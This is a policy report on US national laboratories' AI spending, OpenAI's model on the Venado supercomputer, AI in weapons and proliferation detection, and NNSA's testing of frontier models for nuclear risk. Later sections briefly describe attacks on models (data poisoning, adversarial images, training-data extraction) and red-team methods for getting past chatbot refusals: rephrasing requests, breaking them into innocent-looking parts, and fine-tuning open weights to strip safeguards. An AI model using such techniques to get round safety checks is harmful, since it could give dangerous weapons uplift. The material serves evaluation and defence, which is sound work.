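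Mission's design suggests that simulation will remain an important use of the machine. Some physics programs access memory in irregular patterns and run poorly on GPUs, so they need conventional processors, or CPUs, with fast access to memory. NVIDIA, which supplies the chips, plans to include 2,300 standalone CPUs alongside the GPUs. Galen Shipman, a chief architect at Los Alamos, said the design work had concentrated on memory speed and irregular programs, which he called "largely unmet needs". The laboratory also wants to run AI agents on the CPUs, but a buyer interested only in AI would have had little reason to put so much effort into irregular programs.

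The biggest change in scale may come at Argonne, which does not design weapons. In October 2025, NVIDIA and Oracle announced that they would help build two supercomputers there, Equinox with 10,000 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips and Solstice with 100,000. Venado has 2,560 chips that combine a GPU with a CPU, and another 920 with CPUs only. As planned, Solstice would have about 39 times as many GPUs as Venado.

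### OpenAI's model on Venado

On 30 January 2025, OpenAI and Los Alamos announced an agreement to install one of the company's reasoning models on Venado. Such models work through a problem in steps before they answer. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) said that the company would work with Microsoft and that researchers at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia would share the model. Most of the uses OpenAI listed were civilian, including treating disease and protecting the electricity grid.

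OpenAI also promised to support nuclear security, which it described as reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons. It called this use "highly consequential" and promised a "careful and selective review of use cases", with advice on AI safety from its researchers with security clearances. In a statement the same day, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) put national-security research first and said it would move Venado to a classified network, which OpenAI did not mention.

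Vox reports that in May 2025 OpenAI representatives arrived at Los Alamos with armed guards and locked metal briefcases. The briefcases held the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds. OpenAI normally keeps its weights on computers it controls and lets customers use the model over the internet. Venado has no internet connection, so the company had to bring the weights to the machine. Scientists can therefore ask the model about secret data without sending that data to OpenAI. However, someone probably has to bring in each new model by hand, so Venado's users may have to work with an older model than the public has.

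Vox dates Venado's move to the classified network to August. On 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said only that the move had happened "earlier this year", and confirmed that Venado was now running OpenAI's o3 model. Scientists would use the machine to study how plutonium ages and to work on "effective guardrails against biological threats", among other things. Teresa Robbins, acting administrator of the National Nuclear Security Administration, said the agency was using its computing power to help bring AI into analysing diagnostic data, planning experiments and running facilities (*NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models*, 2025).

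Staff at Los Alamos described broader ambitions to Vox. Mike Lang, who directs the laboratory's National Security AI Office, suggested using AI to find an explosive less likely to go off by accident, or to make weapon components cheaper and easier to manufacture. Cheaper components would help build weapons, a purpose OpenAI had not mentioned in January. Neither OpenAI nor the laboratory explained in their announcements what kinds of use the promised review could reject.

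Users reach the model from their desktop computers, much as the public uses ChatGPT. Grider said demand was overwhelming from the start. "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it," he told Vox. The announcements name only the three weapons laboratories as users, not Pacific Northwest or Oak Ridge, so many nonproliferation specialists may have no access to the model.

### Companies that help pay for machines

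The government usually buys a supercomputer by specifying what it needs and choosing a supplier. For Lux, the U.S. Department of Energy (2025) announced a new kind of public-private partnership, which it said would get the machine built at record speed. AMD is investing alongside the department. According to Jon Peddie Research's *Super duper computer AMD does it again*, Oak Ridge provides the site and runs the machines, while AMD, HPE and Oracle design, build and help pay for them. The government gets early access to new hardware, and the companies get a place to prove designs they can then sell to other customers.

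Bloomberg Government's *AMD and US Department of Energy Enter $1B AI Partnership* (2025) values the deal at $1 billion. That sum covers both Lux and Discovery, but the department ties the new model to Lux alone, so the total doesn't show how much the companies are paying for the shared machine. 3DTested reports that both sides will share the computing power, which could mean a small allowance for AMD or half of the machine. The size of that share, and who gets priority when the machine is full, will matter more to Oak Ridge scientists than the price of the deal.

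Lux has been late. The department promised it for early 2026, and Oak Ridge's director, Stephen Streiffer, said it would be three times as powerful for AI as existing supercomputers. In July 2026, AMD expected funded projects to begin using it in October, according to StorageNewsletter's *AMD AAI 2026* (2026). StorageReview's *AMD's Lux Becomes the First Genesis Mission Supercomputer* described it as still under construction. A year from announcement to first use would still be much faster than for Discovery, which will not start work until 2029. HPE (2025), Discovery's supplier, expects the machine to make researchers ten times as productive on some applications.

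The Argonne machines also rely on company investment, but they still need public money. The administration's $1.2 billion request for AI in FY2027 would support supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge, according to Exchange Monitor's *White House requests $32.8 billion for NNSA in fiscal 2027 topline*. NVIDIA counted seven supercomputer contracts with the department by October 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia unveils Vera Rubin supercomputers for Los Alamos National Laboratory*.

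Under the Venado agreement, by contrast, the government already had the machine and OpenAI supplied the software. Neither side gave a price or an end date when they announced it. If scientists come to depend on the model as quickly as Grider says, the laboratory could find it hard to refuse OpenAI's later terms. Aric Hagberg, who leads computational sciences at Los Alamos, told Vox that for the first time on such a scale "we find ourselves not in a leadership role". The laboratories used to push computer makers to build what weapons science needed, and still do some of that with Mission, but they have much less influence over the AI models.

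### Has AI displaced nuclear work on the machines?

The clearest loss so far has been to open science. In Venado's first year, researchers used it to study materials, disease and the energy grid. Vox reports that Los Alamos cut off a number of unfinished projects when it moved the machine to the classified network, and that this was a major reason for buying Mission and Vision. In August 2025, the laboratory planned to install another AI machine for basic science in 2026. By October, it expected Vision in 2027, and the latest schedule runs into 2028. If Vision is that machine, Los Alamos researchers doing open science will have waited at least two years for a successor to Venado, unless they could get computing time elsewhere.

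Moving Venado to a secure network also benefited nuclear work, because weapons scientists no longer had to share the machine with everyone else. Los Alamos says it had always planned the move, and it announced it before OpenAI delivered the model. AI may have made the move more attractive, but open science might have lost the machine anyway.

On the classified network, AI and simulation could now compete directly for computing time, because Venado still runs weapons simulations. Los Alamos and NNSA do not say in their announcements about Venado how many chips are set aside for the model or how many hours are left for simulation. Without those figures, outsiders cannot calculate how much computing time the model has taken from other users. The model could even free up time if scientists use it to pick the ten most useful simulations out of a hundred, but it could use more if they use it to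 think up a hundred new ones.

Each year the department publishes a list of the projects that win time on its largest open machines through the INCITE competition. These lists are little help here because weapons scientists do their classified calculations on other machines. Vox doesn't quote anyone at Los Alamos complaining about lost simulation time, but most of the people it quotes run computing or AI programmes and have the least reason to complain. A record of how long simulation jobs waited in Venado's queue before and after o3 arrived would be better evidence.

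Future machines may ease the competition. Los Alamos says that Mission and Vision will serve several groups of users at once, and HPE says Mission will deliver four times the performance of its predecessor. Electricity and cooling also set limits. When Keating visited, the computing hall at Los Alamos held six supercomputers and had space cleared for two more. Grider said he had never expected to spend so much time thinking about power and water. Federal officials have since adopted a plan to expand the laboratory that includes another supercomputing complex. Critics say the plan does not properly account for the electricity and water it would use.

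The nonproliferation account funds only a small part of this hardware. It contributes $3 million a year to Tuolumne from FY2025 to FY2027, which completes its $15 million share. NNSA uses lease-to-own contracts for such machines where they offer the best value. For FY2027, the agency has also requested $25 million for Dirac, a machine at Oak Ridge, and plans no further payments for it. Together, the two machines would take about 1.2 per cent of that year's nonproliferation request.

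Dirac appears to be the upgraded machine for modelling uranium centrifuges. Such models could help analysts estimate how much enriched uranium a foreign plant can produce. The programme that maintains nonproliferation skills would pay for the upgrade, but its budget would grow by only $12.4 million in FY2027, about half of Dirac's price. The rest would have to come from other work in that programme or elsewhere in the account, so some nonproliferation researchers may lose funding to Dirac, though not to AI work.

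## What do the laboratories use AI for, and how much of it is AI safety?

AI safety work probably accounts for a few per cent of the AI funding in the FY2027 budget request, though NNSA doesn't publish a figure for it. Most of the rest pays for supercomputers and for using AI as a tool.

### How a fast model replaces a slow simulation

A surrogate is a learned model used in place of a simulation. Suppose a team wants to know how a component's performance depends on ten features, such as the thickness of a layer or the density of a foam. The team picks perhaps 1,000 combinations of values across the range of interest and runs the full simulation on each. Each run gives a simulated result, f(x), for a design, x.

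The team then trains a neural network, g, to predict the results from the designs. Its first predictions are close to random. Training adjusts its parameters a little at a time to shrink the average of (g(x) − f(x))² across the training runs. The team holds back some runs to test the network on designs it wasn't trained on. If the errors are small enough, designers can use the network to scan a huge number of variants and then run the full simulation on the most promising. They can add those runs to the training data and repeat the process.

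If the simulation takes ten hours and the network a hundredth of a second, the simulations used for training take 10,000 hours of computing. The network can then assess a million designs in under three hours, while simulating them would take ten million hours. A team with only 50 designs to compare would do better to simulate them all.

A surrogate is reliable only for designs similar to those in its training data, and it reproduces any mistake in the simulation. A search through a million designs also tends to select those whose performance the surrogate overestimates, because they look best. The team therefore has to check the selected designs with the full simulation. For a warhead, some doubt remains even then, because nobody can explode the new design to check the simulation.

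NNSA funds checks on its simulations under a separate budget heading. Verification tests whether a code solves its equations accurately, and validation tests whether the answers match real observations. The Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities* request for FY2027 includes $75.1 million for the two, two and a half times the amount for a new AI budget line in the same programme. AI surrogates, which approximate these simulations, will need similar checks.

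Sandia and a German research centre, CASUS, built a surrogate called MALA (Materials Learning Algorithms) that predicts the arrangement of electrons in a material, which determines many of the material's properties. Scientists usually calculate this arrangement with density functional theory. In standard versions, the computing required grows roughly with the cube of the number of atoms, so ten times as many atoms need about a thousand times as much computing, and scientists can rarely go beyond a few hundred atoms. MALA predicts the electrons around each point from the atoms nearby, so the computing it needs grows only in proportion to the number of atoms.

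MALA ran more than 5,000 times faster than density functional theory on systems of 2,000 atoms, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. At that rate, a calculation that takes about seven months would take an hour, though speed-ups of this kind normally leave out the time spent producing the training data. Researchers have also run MALA on more than 100,000 atoms, but at that size they can hardly check the answer against the slower method. The department says MALA achieves "chemical accuracy" but gives no error figure. MALA won a research award in 2023, two years before the Genesis order. The department is now adding it to the Genesis platform, so at least part of what the platform will offer is older work.

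### AI in the weapons programme

NNSA plans to go well beyond single surrogates and use AI across both the design and manufacture of weapons. At present, the laboratories design weapons and hand the designs to the plants that build them, a process NNSA considers slow and inefficient. One of the 26 goals in the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* is a linked set of models that covers both stages. Surrogates would predict how a design performs, and "digital twins", models that engineers keep up to date with data from real equipment, would predict how hard it is to make. AI agents would then adjust the design and the manufacturing together. NNSA hopes to deliver new weapons in a fraction of the traditional time and cost.

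Under another challenge, AI agents would invent and test ways to purify plutonium and give scientists only the best options. The department expects this to shorten the process from months to days. It also wants to digitise old paper records, including results from nuclear tests, which the country can't replace without testing again.

Training on such records creates a new security problem. A model could retain weapon-design information in its parameters, and someone who stole the model might be able to extract it. A conventional archive can leak too, but a model that answers questions could also help the thief understand the information.

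Los Alamos has already built a more general research system, URSA (Universal Research and Scientific Agent), whose agents plan research, write and run code, read papers and revise hypotheses. Researchers have used it to look for new materials and to design capsules for inertial confinement fusion, in which lasers or other drivers squeeze a small target until its atoms fuse. Fusion experiments also help weapons scientists because they create some of the conditions inside a nuclear explosion. URSA is more relevant than MALA to anyone who wants to know what a hostile group could do with AI, because it can take on many kinds of task, while MALA can only make one kind of prediction about materials.

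Most of the identifiable money for AI in weapons is in Advanced Simulation and Computing, the NNSA programme that pays for weapons codes and the supercomputers that run them. NNSA requested $909.8 million for the programme for FY2027. Of that, $30 million, about 3 per cent, is for a new budget line, Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Security, which covers secure AI systems for classified data, faster design and certification, the search for new materials, and computers set aside for AI. NNSA describes FY2027 as the second year of its pilot projects and expects to put several into early production use.

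The $30 million excludes money from the 2025 reconciliation law. NNSA gave all of the law's $115 million for AI to Advanced Simulation and Computing, including $106 million for the new AI line, and none to nonproliferation. NNSA plans to spend about $80 million a year on the line from FY2028. With the reconciliation money, the total would reach about $460 million by FY2031.

Other parts of the weapons account also pay for AI. NNSA wants $70 million in FY2027 for secure AI computing at Pacific Northwest. That is more than twice the new money in the AI line, so at least part of it must come from outside that line. The new computing capacity could matter for nonproliferation, because Pacific Northwest has many nonproliferation specialists and was not among the laboratories that Los Alamos named as users of OpenAI's model. Another programme would use AI to index old weapons documents. NNSA doesn't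 publish a total for all this work. Conventional simulation still gets far more money, including an FY2027 payment of $88.5 million for the Mission supercomputer alone.

### How AI looks for hidden weapons work

A country that wants to build a nuclear weapon in secret has to build plants, buy equipment and move material, and each of these can leave traces. Satellites, sensors and trade databases supply far more data than analysts can read. AI can pick out the small part that most deserves an expert's time.

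To analyse satellite images, researchers train a model on pictures that people have labelled. The model divides a new image into small tiles and gives each a score for features such as cooling towers, security fences or fresh digging. Software can also compare images of the same place from different dates and mark what has changed. A reactor is easier to find than an enrichment plant, because a reactor has to get rid of a lot of heat, while a hall full of centrifuges can look like an ordinary warehouse.

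Sensors near a plant may record radiation, vibration, sound or electricity use around the clock. Researchers often train a model only on recordings from normal operation. In one method, a neural network compresses each stretch of data and then reconstructs it. The network reconstructs familiar patterns well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large reconstruction error means that something unusual has happened. The error doesn't show the cause, which could be a faulty pump or a diversion of nuclear material.

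Trade records need a different approach, because almost every item has an innocent use. Many kinds of factories buy vacuum pumps and frequency converters, and centrifuge plants need both. Software can link companies, addresses, directors and shipments in a network called a knowledge graph. Analysts can then search for suspicious combinations, such as a new trading company that buys both items and shares a director with a firm under sanctions. In the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation* request for FY2027, NNSA plans to expand its data analysis for export controls, partly to help enforcement agencies catch goods that pass through countries with weaker controls. NNSA doesn't specify how much of this analysis uses AI.

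In seismic monitoring, analysts distinguish explosions from earthquakes by comparing compression waves with shear waves. An explosion pushes rock outward in all directions and produces strong compression waves. In an earthquake, two sides of a fault slide past each other, which produces relatively stronger shear waves. Both signals from a small explosion may be close to the background noise, and a state can muffle a test further by setting it off in a large cavity. Researchers train models on past recordings to find faint signals and to tell explosions from earthquakes. NNSA's field experiments with small underground explosions will supply better data for this.

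For the Genesis challenge on safeguarding nuclear material, the department wants models that combine satellite images, sensor readings, public information and government data, flag anomalies in near real time, and give analysts evidence with a confidence score. Combining sources could help a lot, as a simple calculation shows.

Suppose one of 10,000 industrial sites is a secret weapons plant. Even a model that detects 90 per cent of such plants and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of innocent sites would flag about 100 innocent sites, so the chance that any given alarm is real would be below 1 per cent. If analysts then checked the flagged sites against a different source with the same error rates, and the two sources made their mistakes independently, only about one innocent site would be flagged by both. An alarm from both sources would be real about 45 per cent of the time, but the chance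 of missing the plant would rise from 10 to 19 per cent.

How much combining sources helps depends on how independent their errors are. If a new chemical factory looks suspicious from above and also buys suspicious equipment, both sources may be wrong for the same reason. A confidence score that ignores this connection will be much too high.

The department promises fewer false alarms and faster detection, but it doesn't set a target for false alarms or missed cases in the safeguards challenge. NNSA doesn't give error rates in its FY2027 plans for its two main detection subprogrammes either. Some results may be secret for good reasons, since a state could use them to work out what it could do undetected. But without error rates, outsiders can't judge whether the AI tools are worth more than the inspectors or sensors the same money could have paid for.

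It is also hard to tell how much money is involved. NNSA requested $296.2 million for Proliferation Detection, the subprogramme that would train most of these models, but that subprogramme also funds many other things, including sensors, field tests and university research. The subprogramme for detecting nuclear explosions would receive $318.4 million, but it also has to build satellite instruments. The weapons account contributes too, including $23 million to adapt weapons codes and expertise for intelligence on foreign nuclear weapons, although NNSA doesn't describe that work as AI.

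### Few real cases, and states that hide them

The main difficulty for detection models is a shortage of real examples to learn from. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and only a few others are known to have tried to build them in secret. North Korea's six nuclear tests are the only ones any country has announced this century.

The known cases also differ. In the 1980s, Iraq tried to enrich uranium with large electromagnets, a method that other countries had abandoned as inefficient. Inspectors discovered the scale of the effort only after the 1991 Gulf War. A model trained to look for centrifuge plants might have missed the electromagnets. NNSA expects more variety in the future because better manufacturing and computing have opened new routes to a weapon.

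Researchers therefore use substitute data. They can simulate a plant and calculate what its sensors would record, or take measurements at civilian and American government facilities. NNSA is developing several test sites that could supply such data, including one for enriching uranium and one for making uranium components. The sites are also meant to train people, because few laboratory staff now have hands-on experience of enriching uranium or making weapons.

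A model can do well on stand-in data for the wrong reasons. If all the recordings of one process come from a single American building, the model may learn to recognize the hum of that building's ventilation instead of the process. Researchers can test for this by training the model on one site and measuring its errors at a site not used in training. Low errors there would be encouraging, but two American sites may still resemble each other more than either resembles a hidden plant abroad.

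A state that wants to hide a weapons programme will also adapt. Before its 1998 nuclear tests, which surprised US intelligence, India did much of the work at night and returned equipment to its usual place before satellites passed over. An opponent that knows an AI model is sorting the images could also build decoys to overload analysts with false alarms, plant false information in public sources, or try out disguises on similar models until one works. NNSA warns that adversaries could use AI to conceal proliferation.

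AI can still help with detection, because a state has to fool every source at once, and the effort can create new traces. But a model's accuracy on past data will overstate how well it performs against someone trying to beat it, so human analysts need to keep examining some cases the model did not flag. The department plans continuous testing and red-teaming for the safeguards system, which could reveal such weaknesses if the testers are free to behave like a resourceful state.

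The department also plans a related system for nuclear emergencies, which may be harder to test. The "continuously learning" system would combine radiation readings, simulations and intelligence reports during a crisis, and the department thinks it could cut the time from detection to response from days to hours. Current tools rely on manual review and on models that don't adapt to new data. However, if a model changes after its safety tests, the results may no longer apply to the version responders are using. The department intends to keep human approval and test the system rigorously, but hasn't explained how often it would repeat the tests.

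### Research on the security of AI itself

The laboratories also study how AI systems can fail or be attacked. Oak Ridge opened a Center for AI Security Research in 2023, with early work on cybersecurity, biometrics, satellite data and nuclear nonproliferation. Researchers in this field study several kinds of attack. An attacker may alter an image so slightly that a person notices nothing but a model misclassifies it. Attackers may also put misleading examples into a model's training data, or query a finished model repeatedly to recover that data.

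Such research counts as AI safety work, though it most directly addresses whether the laboratories can trust their own tools. The methods may partly carry over to tests of commercial chatbots, since researchers who learn how to extract secrets from one model will have some idea of how to attack another.

Through a smaller effort in its simulation programme, NNSA plans to evaluate AI models in order to protect classified information and to understand how AI affects nuclear security work outside the US stockpile. Part of this is probably AI safety work, but NNSA describes the effort in a single line and gives no funding figure.

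The Genesis programme includes very little AI safety research as a goal in itself, and none of its 26 original challenges is about AI safety. Eighteen concern energy, industry or general science, five mainly serve the US weapons programme, and three deal with nonproliferation, nuclear emergencies, and tracing nuclear material to its source.

In the challenges, the department calls for some safety measures, including audit logs, tests of the AI's output, and red-teaming in the safeguards and emergency systems. These are sensible precautions for people who will depend on the tools, and they could also produce useful research on how to test AI in dangerous settings if the laboratories publish what they learn. But the precautions apply to the systems the department is building, and would not cover a commercial model that the public can use.

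The organisation of Genesis follows the same pattern. *About the Genesis Mission*, a Department of Energy slide presentation, describes five laboratory-led teams, which work on data, infrastructure, models, the challenges, and partnerships. Safety could be part of the models team's job, but no team has it as its main task. A reasonable defence is that Genesis is a science programme and that other government offices test AI, including the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). That defence is weaker because the Energy Department's total for AI safety outside Genesis is not large.

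### How large is the safety share?

The best-known figure for the department's AI spending is the $1.2 billion requested for new supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge. The White House's FY2027 budget summary, *Department of Energy*, also calls the request a commitment to AI that underlies "virtually all" of the department's work. But the figure is not a department-wide total for AI, since it excludes the weapons and nonproliferation money already described.

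According to *DOE’s FY27 Budget Request*, an analysis by the Federation of American Scientists, the administration would take the $1.2 billion from infrastructure money that Congress had provided for hydrogen projects. This would probably require using money from cancelled awards. If Congress agreed, the direct cut would fall on hydrogen projects, not nonproliferation. The new account would also cover quantum computing, so the $1.2 billion may not all go to AI.

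The table lists this sum with the other main requests that include AI. The rows can't be added to get a total, because NNSA may pay for the Pacific Northwest machine partly from other lines in the weapons account.

| FY2027 request | Sum | AI safety work that officials describe |
|---|---|---|
| New account for AI and quantum computing | $1.2 billion | None |
| Proliferation Detection | $296.2 million | None; AI is one detection tool among many |
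| Nuclear Threat Science | $200.1 million | Assessing how AI changes nuclear threats; share unpublished |
| Secure AI computing at Pacific Northwest | $70 million | None, though the machine might be able to run classified tests |
| Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Security | $30 million | Possibly some evaluation of models; share unpublished |

Nuclear Threat Science, the subprogramme that leads NNSA's assessment of AI, is the clearest source of AI safety money. Its $200.1 million is about 8 per cent of the nonproliferation request and a sixth of the $1.2 billion. Only part of that sum can be for AI safety, because AI is only one of the subprogramme's tasks.

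AI probably gets much less than an equal share of the budget, because experiments with nuclear materials need special buildings and equipment, while testing a model mainly needs experts' time and access to computers. If AI got a tenth of the budget, that would be $20 million, or 1.7 per cent of the $1.2 billion. A quarter would be $50 million, or about 4 per cent. These fractions are guesses, but only an unusually large AI effort would bring the share near the ceiling.

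The estimate of AI safety's share would rise if it included work at Oak Ridge's AI security centre, NNSA's own evaluations, and research that companies or other agencies pay the laboratories to do. Counting the Genesis awards and the AI used in detection and weapons work would lower it, and those sums are probably larger. A share of a few per cent seems more likely than one above ten per cent.

AI safety's share of AI spending can also mislead, because it depends so much on spending on supercomputers. If Congress leaves out the $1.2 billion for them, as the House has signalled, AI safety will make up a much larger part of the department's AI spending even if the laboratories test no more models. The amount spent on AI safety is a better guide to capacity. If an expert costs $500,000 a year with overheads, $20 million would pay for 40 people, a tiny part of the laboratories' workforce but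 a substantial team for so small a field.

### Does helping AI advance cancel the gain?

Some people who worry about advanced AI think a small testing programme can't make up for a large effort to speed AI up. In their view, every advance leaves less time to develop safeguards, and the laboratories are contributing money, data and scientific talent to these advances. If this work brings dangerous systems even a few months closer, the harm could outweigh the benefits of the testing.

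The strength of this argument depends on the kind of AI. A faster way to calculate the behavior of electrons in a metal does almost nothing to make a general-purpose chatbot more capable, and neither does a model that schedules experiments at a laser. Many of the laboratories' projects are this narrow, so it would be a mistake to count all of them as harmful to safety.

Other projects are relevant to AI progress in general. Congress funded early work on self-improving models for science, and companies in the Genesis consortium can gain access to the laboratories' data and specialists. Two of the department's 26 challenges would also help AI developers directly, one by improving chips, including very efficient ones for AI, and the other by speeding up the construction of data centres. None of the 26 is devoted to making AI safe.

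Even so, the laboratories' work may have little effect on the pace of AI. The leading companies spend tens of billions of dollars a year on computing and would keep building stronger models without Genesis. The laboratories could have more effect where they have something the companies lack, such as data from rare experiments or expertise in chip physics. Nobody has measured how much their work speeds up frontier models, so the claim that it cancels the safety gain is unproven.

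Defenders of the laboratories' AI work reply, with good reason, that evaluators need experience with strong models. NNSA wants to know, for example, how far AI tools combined with publicly available physics codes could help an adversary. Someone who has only typed questions into a chatbot will struggle to answer that, but a physicist who has watched an agent set up a simulation, make a mistake and correct it will have a better idea of what a less skilled person could achieve with the same help. Work with URSA or with OpenAI's model at Los Alamos could provide that experience.

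The need for hands-on experience is a fair argument for the model at Los Alamos and perhaps for the secure machine at Pacific Northwest, but a weak one for the $1.2 billion. Evaluators need good access to current models and enough computing to test them, and a few dozen people can get both without seven new supercomputers. Using a model to finish a task is also different from trying to make it do something dangerous, and NNSA hasn't said how many of its evaluators have worked with the laboratories' own AI systems.

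## How do the laboratories test whether an AI model could help build a nuclear weapon?

An AI company can check whether its model writes harmful computer code by running the code, but it can't check the model's advice on nuclear weapons this way because the correct answers are secret. NNSA began testing commercial models for this risk in April 2024. Its experts question a model on a secure system, judge the answers against what they know, and give the developer a limited account of the results. No published presidential directive has required these tests since June 2026, and very little is public about their results.

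### Why a company cannot test alone

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about designing nuclear weapons or producing material for them is Restricted Data from the moment anyone creates it, unless the government has declassified it. Most other government secrets become secret when an official classifies them. In 1979 the government sued the magazine *The Progressive* to stop it from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb by a journalist who had no security clearance and had worked from unclassified sources. The government won a temporary ban, then dropped the case after others published similar material. A chatbot could likewise combine harmless public facts into a secret, even if its training data contained no classified documents.

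A company can test its model on published nuclear physics. If the model fails an undergraduate exam, it is unlikely to help anyone build a bomb. But the strongest models pass such exams, and a pass shows only that the model can supply published information. Answers that would show real danger go beyond what is published. One wrong detail may make such an answer useless, however confident and well organised it is, and people without clearances can't tell whether it is right.

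Hiring a retired weapons designer wouldn't solve the problem, because the designer would recognise a dangerous answer but could not lawfully explain it to colleagues without clearances. Even marking an answer "correct" could reveal a secret by confirming which of many guesses is right. The company would also need classified computers to store the questions, answers and marks.

The government has the experts, the secrets and the computers, but private companies build the leading models, so each side needs the other. Nearly all testing arrangements are voluntary.

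### Who told the laboratories to run tests

President Biden's October 2023 order told the Energy Department to build tools for evaluating AI models. On 24 October 2024, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) made the department responsible for testing models for nuclear risk, mainly through NNSA. The memorandum assigned the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute to lead unclassified testing for cyber, biological, chemical and other risks, but explicitly excluded nuclear risk from that role. Jill Hruby, who then ran NNSA, said the government had a responsibility to evaluate AI's potential impacts, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024).

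The memorandum gave NNSA 120 days, until 21 February 2025, to "seek to develop" a way of testing models quickly and systematically. NNSA was to have computers for classified and unclassified tests, question sets that could run automatically, an interface for human red-teaming, and the legal and technical means to move a company's model into a government facility. It was to complete its first evaluations by 22 April, each within 30 days of receiving the model.

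The department's first report to the president was due by 21 July 2025, with others at least once a year after that. In each report, the department had to summarise every evaluation, recommend any corrective action, and say whether the testing methods were good enough. Biden did not require a public version. The department also had to share its results with the AI Safety Institute within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information.

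All three deadlines fell after Biden left office. Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day but left the memorandum in place for another 16 months. On 5 June 2026 he rescinded it, along with its associated guidance, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The administration's stated objections, in a White House *Fact Sheet* (2026), were to "ideological mandates" and dependence on single suppliers, not to testing AI models for nuclear risks.

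The public text of the new memorandum does not require anyone to test models for nuclear risk. It requires the energy secretary and others to form partnerships with willing companies to protect their AI from theft and attack, which may include joint red-teaming. It also calls for standard methods of testing AI for national-security use, but that is a different task, because a system can be reliable enough for an intelligence analyst and still contain too much information about weapons. Trump ordered a classified annex within 90 days, by 3 September, which could require testing models for nuclear risk.

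Three days before he signed the memorandum, Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) set up a separate process for testing frontier models. Companies may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. But the order's classified benchmarks measure only cyber abilities, and the order doesn't name the Energy Department among the agencies responsible. It also rules out using its testing provisions to create a licensing requirement. The administration finished the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

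The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that a voluntary process could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part or if the review was too short. Testing AI models for nuclear risks has the same weakness, because a company that doesn't want to know what NNSA would find can choose not to request a test. The exception is a company that publishes its model's weights, since NNSA can then test the model without a request.

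### TRAINS and the Commerce Department

The government formed the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce on 20 November 2024 to connect the agencies that test models. The AI Safety Institute chaired it. Its members included the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Defense and Homeland Security departments, and the National Institutes of Health, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory announced that it was one of the ten (PNNL, 2024). Members agreed to work together on new tests, risk assessments and red-teaming, in areas including radiological and nuclear security.

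TRAINS continued after the change of president. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into CAISI. The following month, the AI Action Plan kept CAISI in charge of evaluating frontier models for national-security risks, with help from agencies that have expertise in nuclear and other weapons. By May 2026 the taskforce had members from more than ten agencies, according to NIST.

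By late October 2026, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). These changes could affect the testing of AI models for nuclear risks, even though the centre doesn't lead it. Under the 2024 memorandum, the centre was the government's main channel for warning a developer about a dangerous model. The memorandum's rescission leaves it unclear who has that job now.

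| Directive or body | Date | Role in nuclear testing | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order | October 2023 | Energy Department to build evaluation tools | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Biden's national security memorandum | October 2024 | NNSA to test frontier models and report yearly | Rescinded in June 2026 |
| TRAINS | November 2024 | Coordination and joint tests | Active in May 2026 |
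| AI Action Plan | July 2025 | CAISI to evaluate models with expert agencies | Current policy, but not binding law |
| Trump's executive order | June 2026 | None; the benchmarks cover cyber abilities | In force |
| Trump's national security memorandum | June 2026 | None in the public text; the annex is classified | In force |

NNSA can continue testing without a presidential instruction if it has the money and companies cooperate. It started testing six months before Biden's memorandum. But the public documents no longer include a deadline or a yearly report, which gave the White House a way to notice if the work stopped.

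### How a test works

The 2024 memorandum and Anthropic's accounts of its work with NNSA show the main steps of an evaluation, though many details are secret.

The first step is to get access to the model. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reports that NNSA started with Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, then tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out that June. Anthropic prepared the model for government use through an existing partnership with Amazon Web Services. The pilot was to run until February 2025. Claude 3 Sonnet was the middle model of its family, weaker than the best one Anthropic was selling when the pilot began. NNSA doesn't need permission to test an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

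The results also depend on which version of the model is tested. Companies train public chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, so a test of the public version may measure the refusals more than the underlying knowledge. A determined user may find a way around the refusals, and someone with the model's weights can often remove them by fine-tuning, or training the model further on a small set of examples. The memorandum therefore required tests of models largely unmodified and, where appropriate, after changes that might improve their performance. A model that is dangerous only after such changes might be acceptable as an online service with safeguards, but not as a free download.

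NNSA then needs somewhere secure to run the model. Anthropic believed its pilot was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment. The experts' questions need protection as well as the model's answers, because asking how to overcome a particular difficulty reveals that it exists. Anthropic's staff therefore can't simply read the transcripts. In June 2026 NNSA (2026) announced a cloud system for Secret and Restricted Data, also with Amazon. It presented the system as part of its digital modernisation, though the system might also make it easier to bring in new models.

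Testers can then put the same automated set of questions to every model and compare the results. Human experts can follow up an interesting answer, rephrase a refused request or break a large problem into innocent-looking parts. Testers may want to know whether a model can recall specialised facts, notice a mistake in a user's plan, explain why a process has failed, or help a buyer avoid export controls. They may also give it software tools and see whether it can finish a technical task with little help.

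The testers have to compare the model's answers with what a person could find without it, because a correct answer isn't necessarily dangerous. Researchers call the difference "uplift". It equals *p*₁ − *p*₀, where *p*₁ is the share of people who complete a task with the model and *p*₀ is the share who complete it with only books and a search engine.

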